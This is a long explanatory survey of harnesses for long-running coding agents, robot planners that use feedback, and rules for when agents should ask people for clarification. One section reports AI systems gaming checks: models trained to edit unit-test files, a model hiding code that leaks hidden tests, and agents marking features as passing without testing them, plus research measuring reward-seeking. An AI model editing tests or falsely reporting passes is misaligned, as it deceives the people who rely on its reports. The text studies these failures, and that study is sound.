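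In November 2025, Justin Young described a harness for agents that work on a project over several sessions in Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long running agents*. One problem it addressed was premature completion. An agent starting a new session partway through a project would find a good deal of working code, but no record in the folder of what was still missing, and declare the project finished.

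Young's harness gives the first session a different prompt from all the others. In this session, an *initializer* agent turns a short request into a detailed feature list. Maxim AI's *The Discipline Layer* reports that the list for a clone of Anthropic's claude.ai had more than 200 features, all of which the initializer marked as failing. An entry might be that a user can start a new chat, type a question and see an answer, along with the steps for testing this. A later agent has to account for every entry still marked as failing before it can call the project finished.

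The initializer also sets up a progress file, a script that starts the app, and a Git repository, which keeps a history of changes to the code. Each later session reads the progress file and the history, runs the script, does a limited amount of work, then saves its changes and updates the progress file. If a change breaks something, the agent can go back to the last working version.

The feature list works only if the agent doesn't rewrite or delete its entries. According to a 2026 talk at AI Engineer Europe, the team stored the list as JSON, a rigid format for structured data, because its models were less likely to overwrite JSON than ordinary formatted text. The format doesn't prevent an agent from deleting an awkward entry.

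Agents also marked features as passing without trying them in the running app. The harness therefore had them operate the app as a user would, through Puppeteer, a tool that controls a web browser. This caught more false passes, but *Effective Harnesses for Long-Running Agents* notes that the agents couldn't easily see some parts of the browser, such as pop-up alerts.

Even so, the coding agent was still judging its own work. The list replaced one vague judgment about the whole project with roughly 200 narrow ones, which are easier to get right and for someone else to check.

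### Why agents overrate their own work

*Harness design for long-running application development* (Prithvi Rajasekaran, Anthropic, March 2026) reports that agents asked to evaluate their own work tended to praise it confidently, even when a person could see that it was mediocre. The bias was worst in visual design, where no test can settle whether the work is good, but the agents also showed poor judgment on tasks with checkable results.

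His account includes no experiment that isolates the cause. One likely cause is that an agent that misunderstood the request will judge its work by the same misunderstanding. Its context also contains its own reasons for thinking each step was right. A separate evaluator avoids this second problem, but may have the same blind spots if it runs on the same model.

Rajasekaran found that separating the two roles wasn't enough to remove the leniency, because the evaluator was still a language model and tended to rate text and code from language models generously. In early runs it found real faults, argued that they weren't serious, and approved the work. It also tested superficially and missed less obvious bugs.

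A separate evaluator helps because a developer can make it stricter without changing the agent that does the work. Rajasekaran read the evaluator's logs, looked for verdicts he disagreed with, and rewrote its prompt to correct them. After several rounds, its grading seemed reasonable to him. He found this much easier than making the working agent critical of itself. However, the evaluator's strictness reflected his own judgment, and it still missed bugs in parts of the app it hadn't explored thoroughly.

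His earlier work on web page design shows how much the criteria for checking a result can influence how an agent produces it. He gave both agents four criteria: overall coherence, originality, handling of technical details such as spacing, and ease of use. He weighted the first two more heavily because Claude already did well on the others. Even the first attempts improved, before the evaluator gave any feedback, so the wording of the criteria was already influencing the agent. When the criteria said that the best designs were "museum quality", the pages started to look alike.

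The agents repeated this cycle 5 to 15 times per page. Scores generally rose, but Rajasekaran regularly preferred a page from the middle of a run to the last one. A harness that keeps only the latest version can therefore discard better work.

### Agreeing on "done" before writing code

To build whole applications, Rajasekaran used three agents. The *planner* expands a request of one to four sentences into a specification of what the product should do. The specification leaves most technical details open, because an early technical mistake could affect everything built on it.

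The *generator* writes the code. In the first version of the harness, it worked in *sprints*, each covering one feature from the specification. The *evaluator* then used the running app through Playwright, another tool for controlling a browser, and tested the database and the interfaces between parts of the program. It graded each sprint on product depth, functionality, visual design and code quality. If any grade fell below a fixed threshold, the sprint failed and the generator received a description of what was wrong.

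A specification at this level is too vague to test against, so before each sprint the generator proposed what it would build and how to verify it. The evaluator reviewed the proposal, and the two exchanged files until they agreed on a *sprint contract*, which defined "done" for that sprint. In one project, the contract for the third sprint had 27 criteria for a game's level editor alone.

Agreeing on the contract first makes it harder for the generator to redefine the task to fit what it has built. But if the generator and evaluator both misinterpret the user's request, the contract will contain the wrong criteria and the evaluator will enforce them.

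### The game-maker comparison

Rajasekaran compared this harness with a single agent on one request, to build a program for making simple two-dimensional games. The program had to include editors for levels and characters, behaviours for game objects, and a mode for test-playing the games. Both systems used Claude Opus 4.5.

The single agent's program looked plausible at first. But when Rajasekaran tried to play a game, the characters appeared on screen and didn't respond to the controls. The code that defined them had no working connection to the code that ran the game, and nothing on the screen indicated this.

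In the three-agent run, the planner turned the same sentence into 16 features spread over ten sprints, including some the user hadn't asked for, such as sound and an AI level designer. Rajasekaran could move a character and play, but the character sank partly into a platform, and one generated level had a wall too high to jump over.

The harness cost more than 20 times as much as the single agent. It produced a better program on this occasion, but the comparison doesn't show which part of the harness was responsible. Some of the gain may simply have come from more computation, because the single agent didn't get a similar budget to test and repair its work. Oota and colleagues handled this problem better by giving their plain agent as many attempts as the search mode. The planner also changed the product, and the person judging the results had designed the harness. Still, the evaluator plausibly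 contributed, because an evaluator that has to play the game is likely to find controls that don't work.

### What a stronger model made unnecessary

Some parts of a harness exist to compensate for a particular model's weaknesses. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to stop work early as it approached what it took to be the end of its context window, a behaviour that developers call "context anxiety". This cause of premature completion is different from the one in Young's harness, and a feature list doesn't fix it. Summarizing the earlier conversation wasn't enough either, so Anthropic's harness had to clear the context and start a new agent with written notes about the state of the work.

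Opus 4.5 largely stopped doing this, so Rajasekaran removed the resets and let the agent continue in one session with automatic summaries. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* uses the same case to argue that the assumptions built into a harness go out of date as models improve, so developers should keep questioning them.

Rajasekaran then tried to simplify the rest of the harness. He first cut it back drastically, but he couldn't match the original results or tell which missing part mattered, so he switched to removing one part at a time. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 during this work. With the new model, the generator no longer needed sprints and could work coherently for more than two hours without them. The planner was still useful, because without it the generator started building straight away and produced an app with fewer features.

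The evaluator now worked at the end of the build instead of after every sprint. It wasted money on tasks that the model could do reliably alone, but still found important gaps on harder ones. Rajasekaran tested the new setup by asking it to build a program for recording and mixing music, which took about four hours and cost $124. The evaluator praised the appearance of the program's first version but reported that it lacked a basic function: users couldn't move clips along the timeline. In the next round, it found that the record button switched on and off but didn't record from the microphone.

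The generator can easily overlook a button like that, since the screen looks right and the button responds. The evaluator also couldn't detect some faults. Claude can't hear, so it couldn't judge whether the music was good.

Anthropic has since released stronger models, and the point at which an evaluator is worth its cost has probably moved again. A check is necessary when the task goes beyond what the current model does reliably, so a developer has to measure that gap again for each model.

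### Passing the check without doing the task

The failures so far could all be honest mistakes, but a model can also learn *reward hacking*, which means getting a high score by exploiting the grader rather than doing the task. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, trained two models on coding tasks by rewarding any solution that passed the unit tests, which are short programs that each check one piece of code. The training didn't penalize any way of passing the tests, and both models learned to edit the test files.

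The problem also appears in models that weren't trained to demonstrate it. Højmark and colleagues recount that in METR's pre-release evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. METR detected more cheating in that model than in any other public model it had evaluated on the same harness. METR has people review suspicious runs and rescore them where necessary, so not every pass counts towards its time horizons.

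A model that edits tests may have learned only that specific behavior, or it may have learned to do whatever it predicts the grader will reward. Højmark and colleagues call the broader tendency *reward-seeking*. Ordinary evaluations can't reveal it when the grader rewards what the user wants, because a reward-seeking model and an obedient one then behave identically.

The promise-breaking experiment described earlier separated the two by giving copies of a model opposite beliefs about the grader. A simpler design, in which the documents described only one authority's preferences, had failed. One test model, trained to please OpenAI's leadership, learned from invented documents that EU law required a certain coding style. It adopted the style because it inferred that the leadership would want to follow the law, so its behaviour changed even though it was still trying to please the leadership.

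Each set of documents therefore gives the grader G and a second authority D opposite preferences. Let f be a feature of the code, such as double quotation marks, and let ¬f be the alternative, single ones. R(G_f, D_¬f) is how often the model uses f when it believes that the grader wants f and the other authority doesn't. Another copy learns the reverse. The measure of reward-seeking is

Δ_f = logit R(G_f, D_¬f) − logit R(G_¬f, D_f)

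where logit p = ln(p / (1 − p)). A positive value means that the model leans towards the grader. Using logits instead of percentages matters when a model already uses a feature nearly all the time, since a percentage of 98 has little room to rise. On this scale, the promise-breaking results come to about 0.7 for the early o3 snapshot and 4.2 for the late one.

The larger experiment used coding styles with no right answer. It covered three style choices and every pairing of four authorities: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and EU law. With two directions for each, the researchers fine-tuned 36 copies of each of four o3 snapshots and tested them on 14 sets of coding tasks. During training, the grader's influence grew relative to each of the other three authorities, while the balance among those three changed much less. This is good evidence that later snapshots weren't just becoming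 more responsive to invented documents in general. The increase was clear on short Python problems and the promise-breaking task, but the evidence was mixed on some of the others.

The reward hackers from Redwood were also tested on short Python problems. On one style choice, the average gap in favour of the grader was 33 percentage points for the ordinary gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, and 86 for the version that had learned to edit tests. For Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open model, the gap rose only from 2 to 15 points. The invented documents never mentioned editing tests, so at least gpt-oss-120b seems to have learned something broader than how to edit them.

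These results don't show how often a deployed model breaks promises or cheats. The o3 snapshots lacked safety training, had learned false claims about the grader and the developer, and were tested in a situation designed to put the two in conflict. The evidence for a rise during training comes from a single run of one model family. For ordinary released models, the evidence concerns coding style. The contrast between gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5 suggests that these models differ a great deal, although documents about OpenAI may have suited Kimi poorly.

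A low score wouldn't show that a deployed model isn't reward-seeking either. Højmark and colleagues had to adjust their documents and training extensively before the method worked reliably, so a low score on a new model could instead mean that the model hadn't adopted the invented beliefs. They suspect that models recall such beliefs less reliably in complex environments. Most of their tasks involved short, simple programs rather than the day-long projects in which a false pass is hardest to notice.

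## How does a robot's planner use reports from sensors and people?

When a sensor, model or person reports whether a robot has picked up a cup, that report has to reach the language model that plans the next step. *Inner Monologue* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2022) passed such reports to language models that could read only text. Its robots and models are long out of date, but it is a good place to start because it tested several kinds of feedback separately.

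### How SayCan chooses a skill

Huang and colleagues built their kitchen robot on SayCan, a system that *Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (Ahn, Brohan and colleagues, 2022) had introduced three months earlier. The robot has wheels, one arm and a collection of *skills*, short behaviours such as finding a sponge or picking up a can. Engineers trained or scripted these skills in advance and gave each one a short text description. The language model only helps to choose which skill runs next and does not move the arm itself.

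For each skill k, with description ℓₖ, SayCan multiplies two probabilities:

score(k) = p(ℓₖ | i, steps so far) × p(success | s, k)

The first is the probability the language model assigns to ℓₖ as the next step in an answer to the instruction i. The second comes from a *value function*, a neural network trained by reinforcement learning to estimate the chance that the skill would work, given the camera image of the current state s.

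Suppose someone has spilled a drink and no sponge is in view. The language model might give "pick up the sponge" a probability of 0.6 and "find a sponge" 0.3. If their chances of success are 0.1 and 0.9, multiplying gives scores of 0.06 and 0.27, so the robot looks for a sponge first. SayCan then adds that step to the text and scores every skill again, repeating this until "done" gets the highest score.

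Given 101 instructions in a mock kitchen, SayCan chose a correct sequence of skills for 84% and successfully carried out 74%. Without the value functions, it chose a correct sequence for only 67%.

SayCan adds each step to the text its language model reads, whether or not the step worked. If the sponge slips out of the gripper, the text still lists picking it up, and the language model goes on to suggest bringing it to the user. The value functions take the new camera image as input, so they may give a low score to a skill that requires holding the sponge. But nothing in the text indicates that the robot needs to pick it up again. Ahn and colleagues acknowledge that the planner may lack the feedback it needs when a skill fails.

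### Turning reports into text

Inner Monologue adds the missing feedback to the prompt. When a detector in the kitchen judged that a grasp had failed, the harness wrote "success: no" right after that step. This report becomes part of the history hₜ, so the language model needs no extra training to use it. In one of the prompt's worked examples, the robot fails twice to pick up a bottle of water and tries a third time.

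Huang and colleagues tested several sources of feedback. *Success detection* is a yes-or-no judgment of whether the last skill worked. *Passive scene description* reaches the planner automatically in a fixed format, usually a list of the objects in view. *Active scene description* is provided only when the planner asks a question in ordinary language. A person or an image-reading model could answer, but in these experiments only people did.

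The planner can ask questions because it ends each step with either "and continue" or "and ask". In one example, a user wants a drink from the counter. The robot goes there and asks which drink the user would prefer, the user asks for something without much sugar, and the robot picks up the tea. The question is an action within the task, like a grasp. Unlike a thought in ReAct, it brings back an observation, the user's answer, and the next step depends on that answer.

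The robot can also ask a person for information it would otherwise get from a sensor. In another example, it asks whether it has emptied a drawer, is told that a can of Coke is still inside, and goes back for it. These examples showed the planner how to ask questions but gave it no rule for deciding when a question is worth interrupting someone.

### Blocks and bowls in simulation

The first experiment used a simulated arm and a table with up to four blocks and three bowls. Huang and colleagues added random noise to the camera image and the arm's movements so that some moves would fail. They ran each task 50 times, with at most 15 steps per run. The planner was a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

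All three versions of the planner received a list of the objects at the start. One got nothing else, another also got a success report after each move, and the third got progress reports instead of success reports. The third version first turned the instruction into a list of conditions, such as each block being in the bowl of its own colour. After each move, software listed the conditions that held, and the model wrote down what was left to do.

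| Task | Objects only | Objects + success | Objects + progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up one object and place it | 80% | 90% | 94% |
| Stack all the blocks | 4% | 10% | 26% |
| All blocks to one corner or side | 30% | 28% | 30% |
| All blocks in one bowl | 52% | 46% | 56% |
| Blocks in different corners | 20% | 20% | 26% |
| Blocks in matching bowls | 56% | 70% | 82% |
| Blocks in mismatched bowls | 62% | 76% | 86% |
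| Stack all blocks at a corner or side | 0% | 4% | 6% |

Success reports raised the score for matching blocks to bowls from 56% to 70%, and progress reports raised it to 82%. When all the blocks had to go in one bowl, the score fell from 52% to 46% with success reports, but that is a difference of three episodes out of 50, so the reports probably had no effect. The rise from 56% to 70% is only seven episodes, so it is somewhat uncertain too. The evidence for progress reports is considerably stronger, since the average scores over the eight tasks were 38% with objects only, 43% with success reports and 51% with progress reports.

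A success report covers only the latest move, which probably explains much of the difference. In one worked example, the robot is moving three blocks to a corner, but by the time the third is in place, the first is no longer there. A success report would still be positive, because the last move worked. But the progress report no longer lists the first block, so the planner moves it back.

The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of the progress reports, because the version that received them also wrote out its reasoning about what remained, which may have helped by itself. The reports also came from the simulator's record of where everything was, which is far more reliable than a camera.

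Stopping at the wrong time may also have contributed to the failures. Huang and colleagues also trained a controller that had no language model on four of the tasks. It got all the blocks into one bowl 94% of the time when the simulator signaled when to stop, so the arm was physically capable of the task. It succeeded 32% of the time when it ran for a fixed number of steps. The same controller scored zero on the tasks it hadn't trained on, including matching blocks to bowls.

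### A real table and a real kitchen

The next experiment used a real robot arm with a suction gripper and a camera on its wrist. In one task, the arm had to finish a stack of three blocks that already had two in place. The lower one was hidden, so the camera saw only two blocks at first. In the other task, the arm had to sort fruit and bottles from a cluttered plate onto separate plates. Huang and colleagues again added noise to the arm's movements, and ran each task ten times per method.

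A planner that looked at the table only once, at the start, succeeded in 20% of runs. Updating its list of objects after every step raised this to 45%, and giving it success reports instead raised it to 40%. With both, the planner succeeded in 90% of runs, including all ten stacking runs. Without updated lists, it left hidden objects out of its plans, and without success reports, it didn't retry failed moves.

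A kitchen experiment compared SayCan with two versions of Inner Monologue over 120 runs. In some runs, people interfered to make a skill fail.

| Tasks | SayCan | With success reports | With success and object reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picking up items, undisturbed | 50% | 62.5% | 75% |
| Fetching and clearing away, undisturbed | 50% | 50% | 75% |
| Drawers, undisturbed | 83.3% | 83.3% | 100% |
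| Picking up items, disturbed | 12.5% | 25% | 33.3% |
| Fetching and clearing away, disturbed | 0% | 25% | 75% |
| Drawers, disturbed | 0% | 44.4% | 44.4% |
| All runs | 30.8% | 48.7% | 60.4% |

The 120 runs were spread over 18 combinations, so the figures in the upper rows are based on an average of about seven runs each, and the totals are more reliable. The overall pattern still makes sense. SayCan almost never recovered from a forced failure because it had no way to detect one.

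The success reports came from two neural networks. The first compared the camera images from before and after a skill and estimated the chance that it had worked. If the chance was high enough, the second used the same images to predict which of all its skills the robot had just performed. The step counted as a success only if the prediction matched the skill the planner had chosen. This second check was meant to reduce false successes, which leave the planner with wrong information about the kitchen, whereas a false failure only makes the robot repeat a step.

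The robot scored 60.4% in the kitchen with object lists supplied by people, so it wasn't fully automatic. When Huang and colleagues tried two existing object detectors on ten sample runs, the more accurate one missed 28% of the objects. Even when the reports were correct, the planner sometimes ignored them and chose a skill for an object that wasn't there.

### Changing the instruction partway through

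Huang and colleagues also demonstrated some behaviour that they didn't measure. In one run, a person gave the robot a new instruction mid-task and then told it to finish the previous task, and the planner switched correctly both times. In another, the planner responded to "please stop" by choosing "done".

In a third run, the robot was told to put any two blocks in a purple bowl. It tried to pick up a purple block that the researchers had deliberately made too heavy. When a person told it the block was too heavy, the planner proposed finding a lighter one, which worked. This subgoal was new, but the user's goal hadn't changed, because two lighter blocks satisfied the original instruction. Huang and colleagues present this as the planner proposing its own goal when the first becomes infeasible, which is accurate only for the subgoal.

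These are selected examples with no success rates, and Huang and colleagues report that such behaviour was inconsistent. They also say the behaviour goes beyond the examples in the prompt. That claim is only partly convincing for changed instructions, because one of their prompts for the kitchen robot included a person who changed their mind about throwing away a lime soda.

### Planners that watch the video themselves

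Newer planners can read images, so they don't need a separate detector to turn everything into text. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (Gemini Robotics Team, 2025) pairs two models from Google DeepMind. The *orchestrator* plans the task and passes one written instruction at a time to a *vision-language-action model*, which turns the instruction and camera images into movements. The orchestrator also judges when a step has succeeded and the next one should start.

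They tested this design on eight long tasks, such as packing a suitcase, using two orchestrators with the same action model. With the general-purpose Gemini 2.5 Flash as the orchestrator, 44.5% of subtasks failed. With Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a model specialized for reasoning about physical scenes, 22% failed. Most of the improvement came from a drop in planning errors, from 25.5% to 9%. With either orchestrator, ending a step too early or too late caused fewer failures than planning errors did (6% and 4%, respectively). In a separate test on recorded video, slow answers were a problem because a judgment about a moving robot is soon out of date.

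*Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) announced Google DeepMind's current planner in July. Gemini Robotics ER 2 judges progress from continuous video in two ways. It places the current frame in one of five bands, from 0–20% complete to 80–100%, and it identifies the moment when something important happens, such as a cup becoming full. It chose the right band 57.4% of the time, compared with about 20% for random guessing. It identified moments with 91.3% accuracy and an average error of just under a second, though even that error could cause a spill when a robot is pouring coffee.

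Its planning loop resembles Inner Monologue's. In Google's developer guide *Robotics with streaming*, each of the robot's skills is a tool that the model can call, and the result goes back to the model before it picks the next action. New video frames alone don't make the model respond, so the harness also sends a "heartbeat" once a second, containing the latest frame and a short prompt. The model then decides whether to let the current step continue, start the next one, or report that the whole task is finished. Hansen and Xu describe the planner retrying a failed step without restarting the task. But Google's sample heartbeat prompt has no instruction for a step that has gone wrong, so a developer who copies it relies on the model to work out what to do.

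In *Addressing the Orchestration Gap in Generalist Robots via Physical Agency*, Galanti, Shah and Dao (2026) measured how much difference such a loop makes to a robot whose skills stay the same. Their system, Pigey, uses a general-purpose language model, Claude Opus 4.7, to direct two existing skill systems, a vision-language-action model and TiPToP. TiPToP plans a grasp and a placement together and carries them out without checking. Pigey splits these into separate steps, so the robot doesn't try to place an object until a sensor reading of the gripper's width confirms that it is holding something. The language model also checks the camera image to see whether the robot has the right object. If the skill's software reports success but the gripper is empty, the step counts as a failure. Some failures come with a reason, such as an object being out of reach. After two failed grasps, the planner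 switches to the other skill system.

Across 30 real tasks with five attempts each, the action model alone succeeded 16.7% of the time, TiPToP 48.7% and Pigey 97.3%. Feedback doesn't explain all of this difference, because Pigey also breaks instructions into steps, keeps a memory, and can use both skill systems. Galanti and colleagues also chose most of the tasks to require reasoning that the action model lacks. The simplest tasks, with one named object to move, show the effect of checking more clearly. TiPToP succeeded on 80% of those and Pigey on 100%, because Pigey detected an empty gripper and tried again. When someone moved or removed objects partway through, TiPToP never succeeded, while Pigey succeeded 90% of the time.

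These checks are still sometimes wrong. In *MAESTRO* (2025), people reviewed 372 of another robot agent's judgments about whether a step had worked. The agent recognized 99% of the real successes, but 15% of the steps it accepted as successful had failed. Galanti and colleagues report the same weakness in Pigey, whose planner can accept a poor grasp as a success when something blocks the camera's view, and then base its next steps on that error.

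## When should an agent ask a person instead of acting?

A sensor can show whether a robot is holding a bowl, but not whether it is the bowl the robot's owner meant. Suppose the owner says "Put the bowl in the microwave" when there are two bowls on the counter, one plastic and one metal. The instruction is an *underspecified request*, meaning that it leaves out information the agent needs to choose the right action.

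Uncertainty about the request is different from uncertainty about how to carry it out. If the robot is unsure whether its gripper can lift a bowl, it can try, check the gripper and try again. Trying doesn't help when the robot is unsure which bowl the owner wants. It could put the wrong bowl in the microwave, and every sensor would report success. In the earlier notation, the owner's sentence fits two sets S_G, one for each bowl, and only the owner knows which set is the goal.

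Babu and Shukla (2026), in *GIST-CMTF*, use the term *wrong-goal execution* for cases where an agent follows a valid series of steps towards a goal that the user didn't intend. Their example is "take care of this email", which could mean summarizing it, replying to it, archiving it or deleting it. An agent may delete the email without any errors when the user wanted something else.

An agent can ask a person for help, which gives it a brief communication goal in the middle of its task. But it needs a rule for when to ask, and Inner Monologue did not have one.

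### KnowNo: asking when more than one option is plausible

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) introduced KnowNo, a rule for deciding when to ask that comes with a statistical guarantee. It turns each planning step into a multiple-choice question. The language model reads the instruction and a description of the scene, then writes four possible next steps, labelled A to D. The software adds option E, "an option not listed here". The model then has to pick a letter, and the probability it gives each letter is that option's confidence score, f(x, y), where x is the prompt text and y is the option. KnowNo scores letters instead of whole sentences because a sentence's probability depends heavily on its length.

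A score of 0.48 doesn't mean that an option is right 48% of the time. KnowNo therefore sets its threshold by *conformal prediction*, a statistical method that uses past cases to work out how low the score of a right answer tends to fall. The developer collects N practice scenarios, labels the right option yᵢ in each one, and calculates

κᵢ = 1 − f(xᵢ, yᵢ)

which is large when the model gave the right option a low score. The developer also chooses ε, the failure rate they are willing to accept. The *calibration quantile* q̂ is the value in position ⌈(N + 1)(1 − ε)⌉ when the κ values are in order from smallest to largest. (The brackets mean rounding up.) In a new scenario, KnowNo keeps every option that scores at least 1 − q̂:

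C(x) = {y : f(x, y) ≥ 1 − q̂}

If exactly one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, it asks a person to choose.

For example, a developer might have nine practice scenarios and accept a failure rate of 20%. Suppose the model's scores for the right options were 0.95, 0.91, 0.88, 0.80, 0.74, 0.66, 0.52, 0.35 and 0.20. Since (9 + 1) × 0.8 = 8, q̂ is the eighth-smallest value of κ (one minus the right option's score), which is 0.65, and the threshold is 1 − 0.65 = 0.35. At the counter, the model gives the plastic bowl 0.48 and the metal bowl 0.41, and the other three options share the remaining 0.11. Both bowls pass the threshold, so the robot asks which one to use. If the scores had been 0.80 and 0.12, it would have picked up the plastic bowl without asking.

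### What KnowNo guarantees

Over many new scenarios, the robot is guaranteed to complete at least a share 1 − ε of its tasks. The nine practice scenarios show why. If a tenth scenario is of the same kind, the score of its right option is equally likely to land in any of ten positions: above all nine earlier scores, below them all, or in one of the eight gaps between them. Only two of these are below 0.35, so the right option stays in the set 80% of the time. When it does, a person who answers correctly will steer the robot to it.

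A sample of nine scenarios could easily be unrepresentative. Ren and colleagues used 400 and made the threshold slightly stricter, so that the promised rate would hold with 99% probability for the sample they collected. For tasks with several steps, they scored the whole sequence by the lowest score the right option received at any step, which lets a single threshold cover the whole task.

The guarantee holds even if the model's scores are inaccurate, though the robot then asks for help more often. When Ren and colleagues switched from Google's PaLM 2 to GPT-3.5, which was biased towards the letters D and E, the system still planned correctly 87% of the time, against a target of 85%, but it asked for help in 86% of cases instead of 67%.

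Other assumptions matter more. New scenarios must come from the same distribution as the practice ones, so a threshold set in one kitchen is not guaranteed to work in another with different objects or a different owner. The text must describe the scene correctly, the person must answer accurately, and the robot must be able to carry out the step it chooses. In a real office kitchen, KnowNo picked a correct plan 87% of the time, but the robot completed only 76% of the tasks.

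Ren and colleagues report that KnowNo needed 10–24% less help than other methods. The main comparison was with a simpler rule that adds options in order of score until their total score passes a set level. In the kitchen, with both rules tuned to be right equally often, KnowNo asked for help in 67% of cases and the simpler rule in 81%. The largest reduction was in simulated tasks with especially ambiguous instructions.

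Even with the improved rule, a robot arm that had to sort three toy foods by a person's partly hidden preferences asked at least one question in 92% of trials. These scenarios were designed to be ambiguous, and a robot that never asked planned correctly in only 41% of them, so the arm would probably ask less often in ordinary use.

KnowNo's threshold also doesn't depend on how serious a mistake would be. If the scores are the same, the robot makes the same decision about whether to ask, even though putting a metal bowl in a microwave could start a fire and picking the wrong bowl for cereal is a minor nuisance.

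### Asking when the answer is worth the interruption

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, bring the stakes into the decision, using an idea from decision theory that dates from the 1960s. Let θ be something the user might want, b(θ) the probability that the agent assigns to it, and U(θ, a) the value of taking action a if θ is what the user wants. An agent that acts now should take the action with the highest expected value, which is

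V(b) = maxₐ Σ_θ b(θ) U(θ, a)

Now suppose the agent first asks question q and gets answer y. Its beliefs change to b_y, and it can choose the best action under those. The *value of information* is the average improvement over the answers it might get:

VoI(q) = Σ_y p(y | q, b) V(b_y) − V(b)

The agent should ask a question q only if VoI(q) is greater than c, where c represents the time and effort the question takes from the user. When several questions pass this test, the agent asks the one with the largest net gain. It repeats the calculation after each answer and acts once no remaining question is worth asking.

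Suppose the robot is 70% sure that the owner wants the plastic bowl. The wrong bowl is worth 0, asking a question subtracts 1, and the answer would settle which bowl the owner wants.

| | Right bowl worth 10 | Right bowl worth 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value of acting now | 0.7 × 10 = 7 | 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 |
| Expected value after the answer | 10 | 1 |
| Value of information | 3 | 0.3 |
| After subtracting the question's cost | 2 | −0.7 |
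| Decision | Ask | Act |

The robot is equally unsure in both columns, so a rule based only on confidence would treat them the same way. The difference is even larger when a mistake would do harm. If the robot were 95% sure, with the right bowl worth 10 and the wrong bowl worth 0, asking would gain only 0.5, so it should act. If the wrong bowl would wreck the microwave, at a value of −20, asking would gain 1.5, so the robot should ask despite being 95% sure.

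The formula can also allow for unreliable answers, whereas KnowNo's guarantee assumes that answers are reliable. In the left-hand column, if the owner names the right bowl only 80% of the time, the expected value after asking falls from 10 to 8, and asking is now no better or worse than acting without asking. A question has no value if its answer couldn't change the robot's choice, even if the robot would learn a lot from it.

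Dong and colleagues have a language model estimate the quantities in the formula. The model assigns a probability to each thing the user might want. For each candidate question, it predicts how likely each answer is and revises its probabilities as if it had received that answer. To keep this manageable, the questions are multiple-choice or yes-or-no, and the agent looks only one question ahead, so it may undervalue a question that is useful only when combined with a later one.

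The tests of the value-of-information rule used GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on four tasks: guessing an animal from a list of 100, diagnosing one of 15 diseases, recommending a flight based on a user's earlier choices, and buying products in WebShop after details had been removed from the request. The alternatives were to ask nothing, ask a fixed number of questions, let the model decide when to stop asking, or ask until the model's stated confidence passed a threshold. The rule matched or beat the best of these in 18 of 20 conditions, even though the alternatives were tuned for each condition.

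The results below are for Gemini on the two guessing games combined, where a correct diagnosis was worth ten times as much as a correctly guessed animal. The scores include the penalty for asking questions.

| Cost per question | Best tuned alternative | Value-of-information rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.30 | 8.64 |
| 0.02 | 6.88 | 7.72 |
| 0.05 | 3.65 | 5.01 |
| 0.10 | 2.28 | 1.38 |
| 0.20 | 0.00 | −0.96 |

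When the penalty for asking a question was highest, at 0.20, the rule lost to the best policy, which was to ask nothing and score zero. The agent still asked questions whose answers improved its score by less than the penalty. An agent with accurate probabilities shouldn't do that on average, so this one probably overestimated how much the answers would help.

The main weakness of the value-of-information rule is that it takes the model's probabilities as they are. Suppose the robot's confidence about the bowl is 95% when it should be 70%. It will calculate that asking is worth 0.5 and act, although asking is actually worth 3. KnowNo uses its practice scenarios to correct for such errors. Dong and colleagues found that the model's probabilities were reasonably accurate for animals and less so for diseases, where mistakes matter most.

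They call the method parameter-free, which is true only in the sense that it has no confidence threshold to tune. Someone still has to decide how much to value a right answer and how much to penalize a question, and the tenth interruption probably bothers a user more than the first. The experiments also used questions prepared in advance, so they tested whether the agent could tell when to ask, but not whether it could think of a good question.

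Babu and Shukla take stakes into account more crudely. Their agent asks the user when its leading guess about the user's goal has a low score or one too close to the runner-up's, and one version must be more confident before it sends, deletes or shares anything. On 120 controlled tasks with seven models, the rate of acting on the wrong goal fell from 19.4%, when the agent always followed its leading guess, to 2.5%. Many of those tasks were ambiguous by design, which favours a system that can ask.

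### Separating doubt about the request from doubt about the action

Many agents report a single confidence score, which doesn't distinguish between causes of uncertainty. A shopping agent's score may be low because it is struggling to choose among hundreds of similar shirts or because the user hasn't mentioned a colour, and it needs to ask the user only if the colour is missing.

In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, Matsnev (2026) prompts the agent to report two numbers at every step. *Request uncertainty* runs from 0, if the goal is fully specified, to 1, if critical details are missing. *Action confidence* is how sure the agent is that its chosen action will help, given its current understanding of the goal. The agent reports request uncertainty before choosing an action and must ask for clarification if that number is 0.5 or more. The method needs no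 training and no access to the model's internal probabilities, which many commercial models don't expose.

Matsnev tested the prompt on versions of WebShop and ALFWorld in which half the tasks were underspecified. An ALFWorld instruction might become "put a mug somewhere". If the agent asked about one of these tasks, it received the full instruction and carried on. All the agents could ask, but in two comparison methods the agent reported only one confidence figure, and in one of these it also kept its past confidence reports in the history.

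The results use the *F1 score*, which combines precision (the share of the agent's requests for clarification that came on underspecified tasks) with recall (the share of underspecified tasks on which it asked):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Averaged over five models, separating the two kinds of uncertainty raised F1 on ALFWorld to 0.68, compared with 0.39 for a single confidence figure and 0.50 for a single figure kept in the history. On WebShop, the F1 scores were 0.46, 0.18 and 0.21, in the same order.

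These are large improvements from a low base. Because half the tasks were underspecified, an agent that always asked would have a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an F1 score of 0.67. The new prompt barely beats that score on ALFWorld and falls well short of it on WebShop. Accuracy is more informative here because it also gives credit for not asking when the request is clear. It rose from 58% with a single figure to 68% on ALFWorld, and from 32% to 49% on WebShop, which is no better than chance. The single-figure agents did worse than chance there because several of them asked more often about complete requests than about vague ones. A detailed request is harder to match to a product, so they may have mistaken a hard search for an unclear request, which is the error the method aims to prevent.

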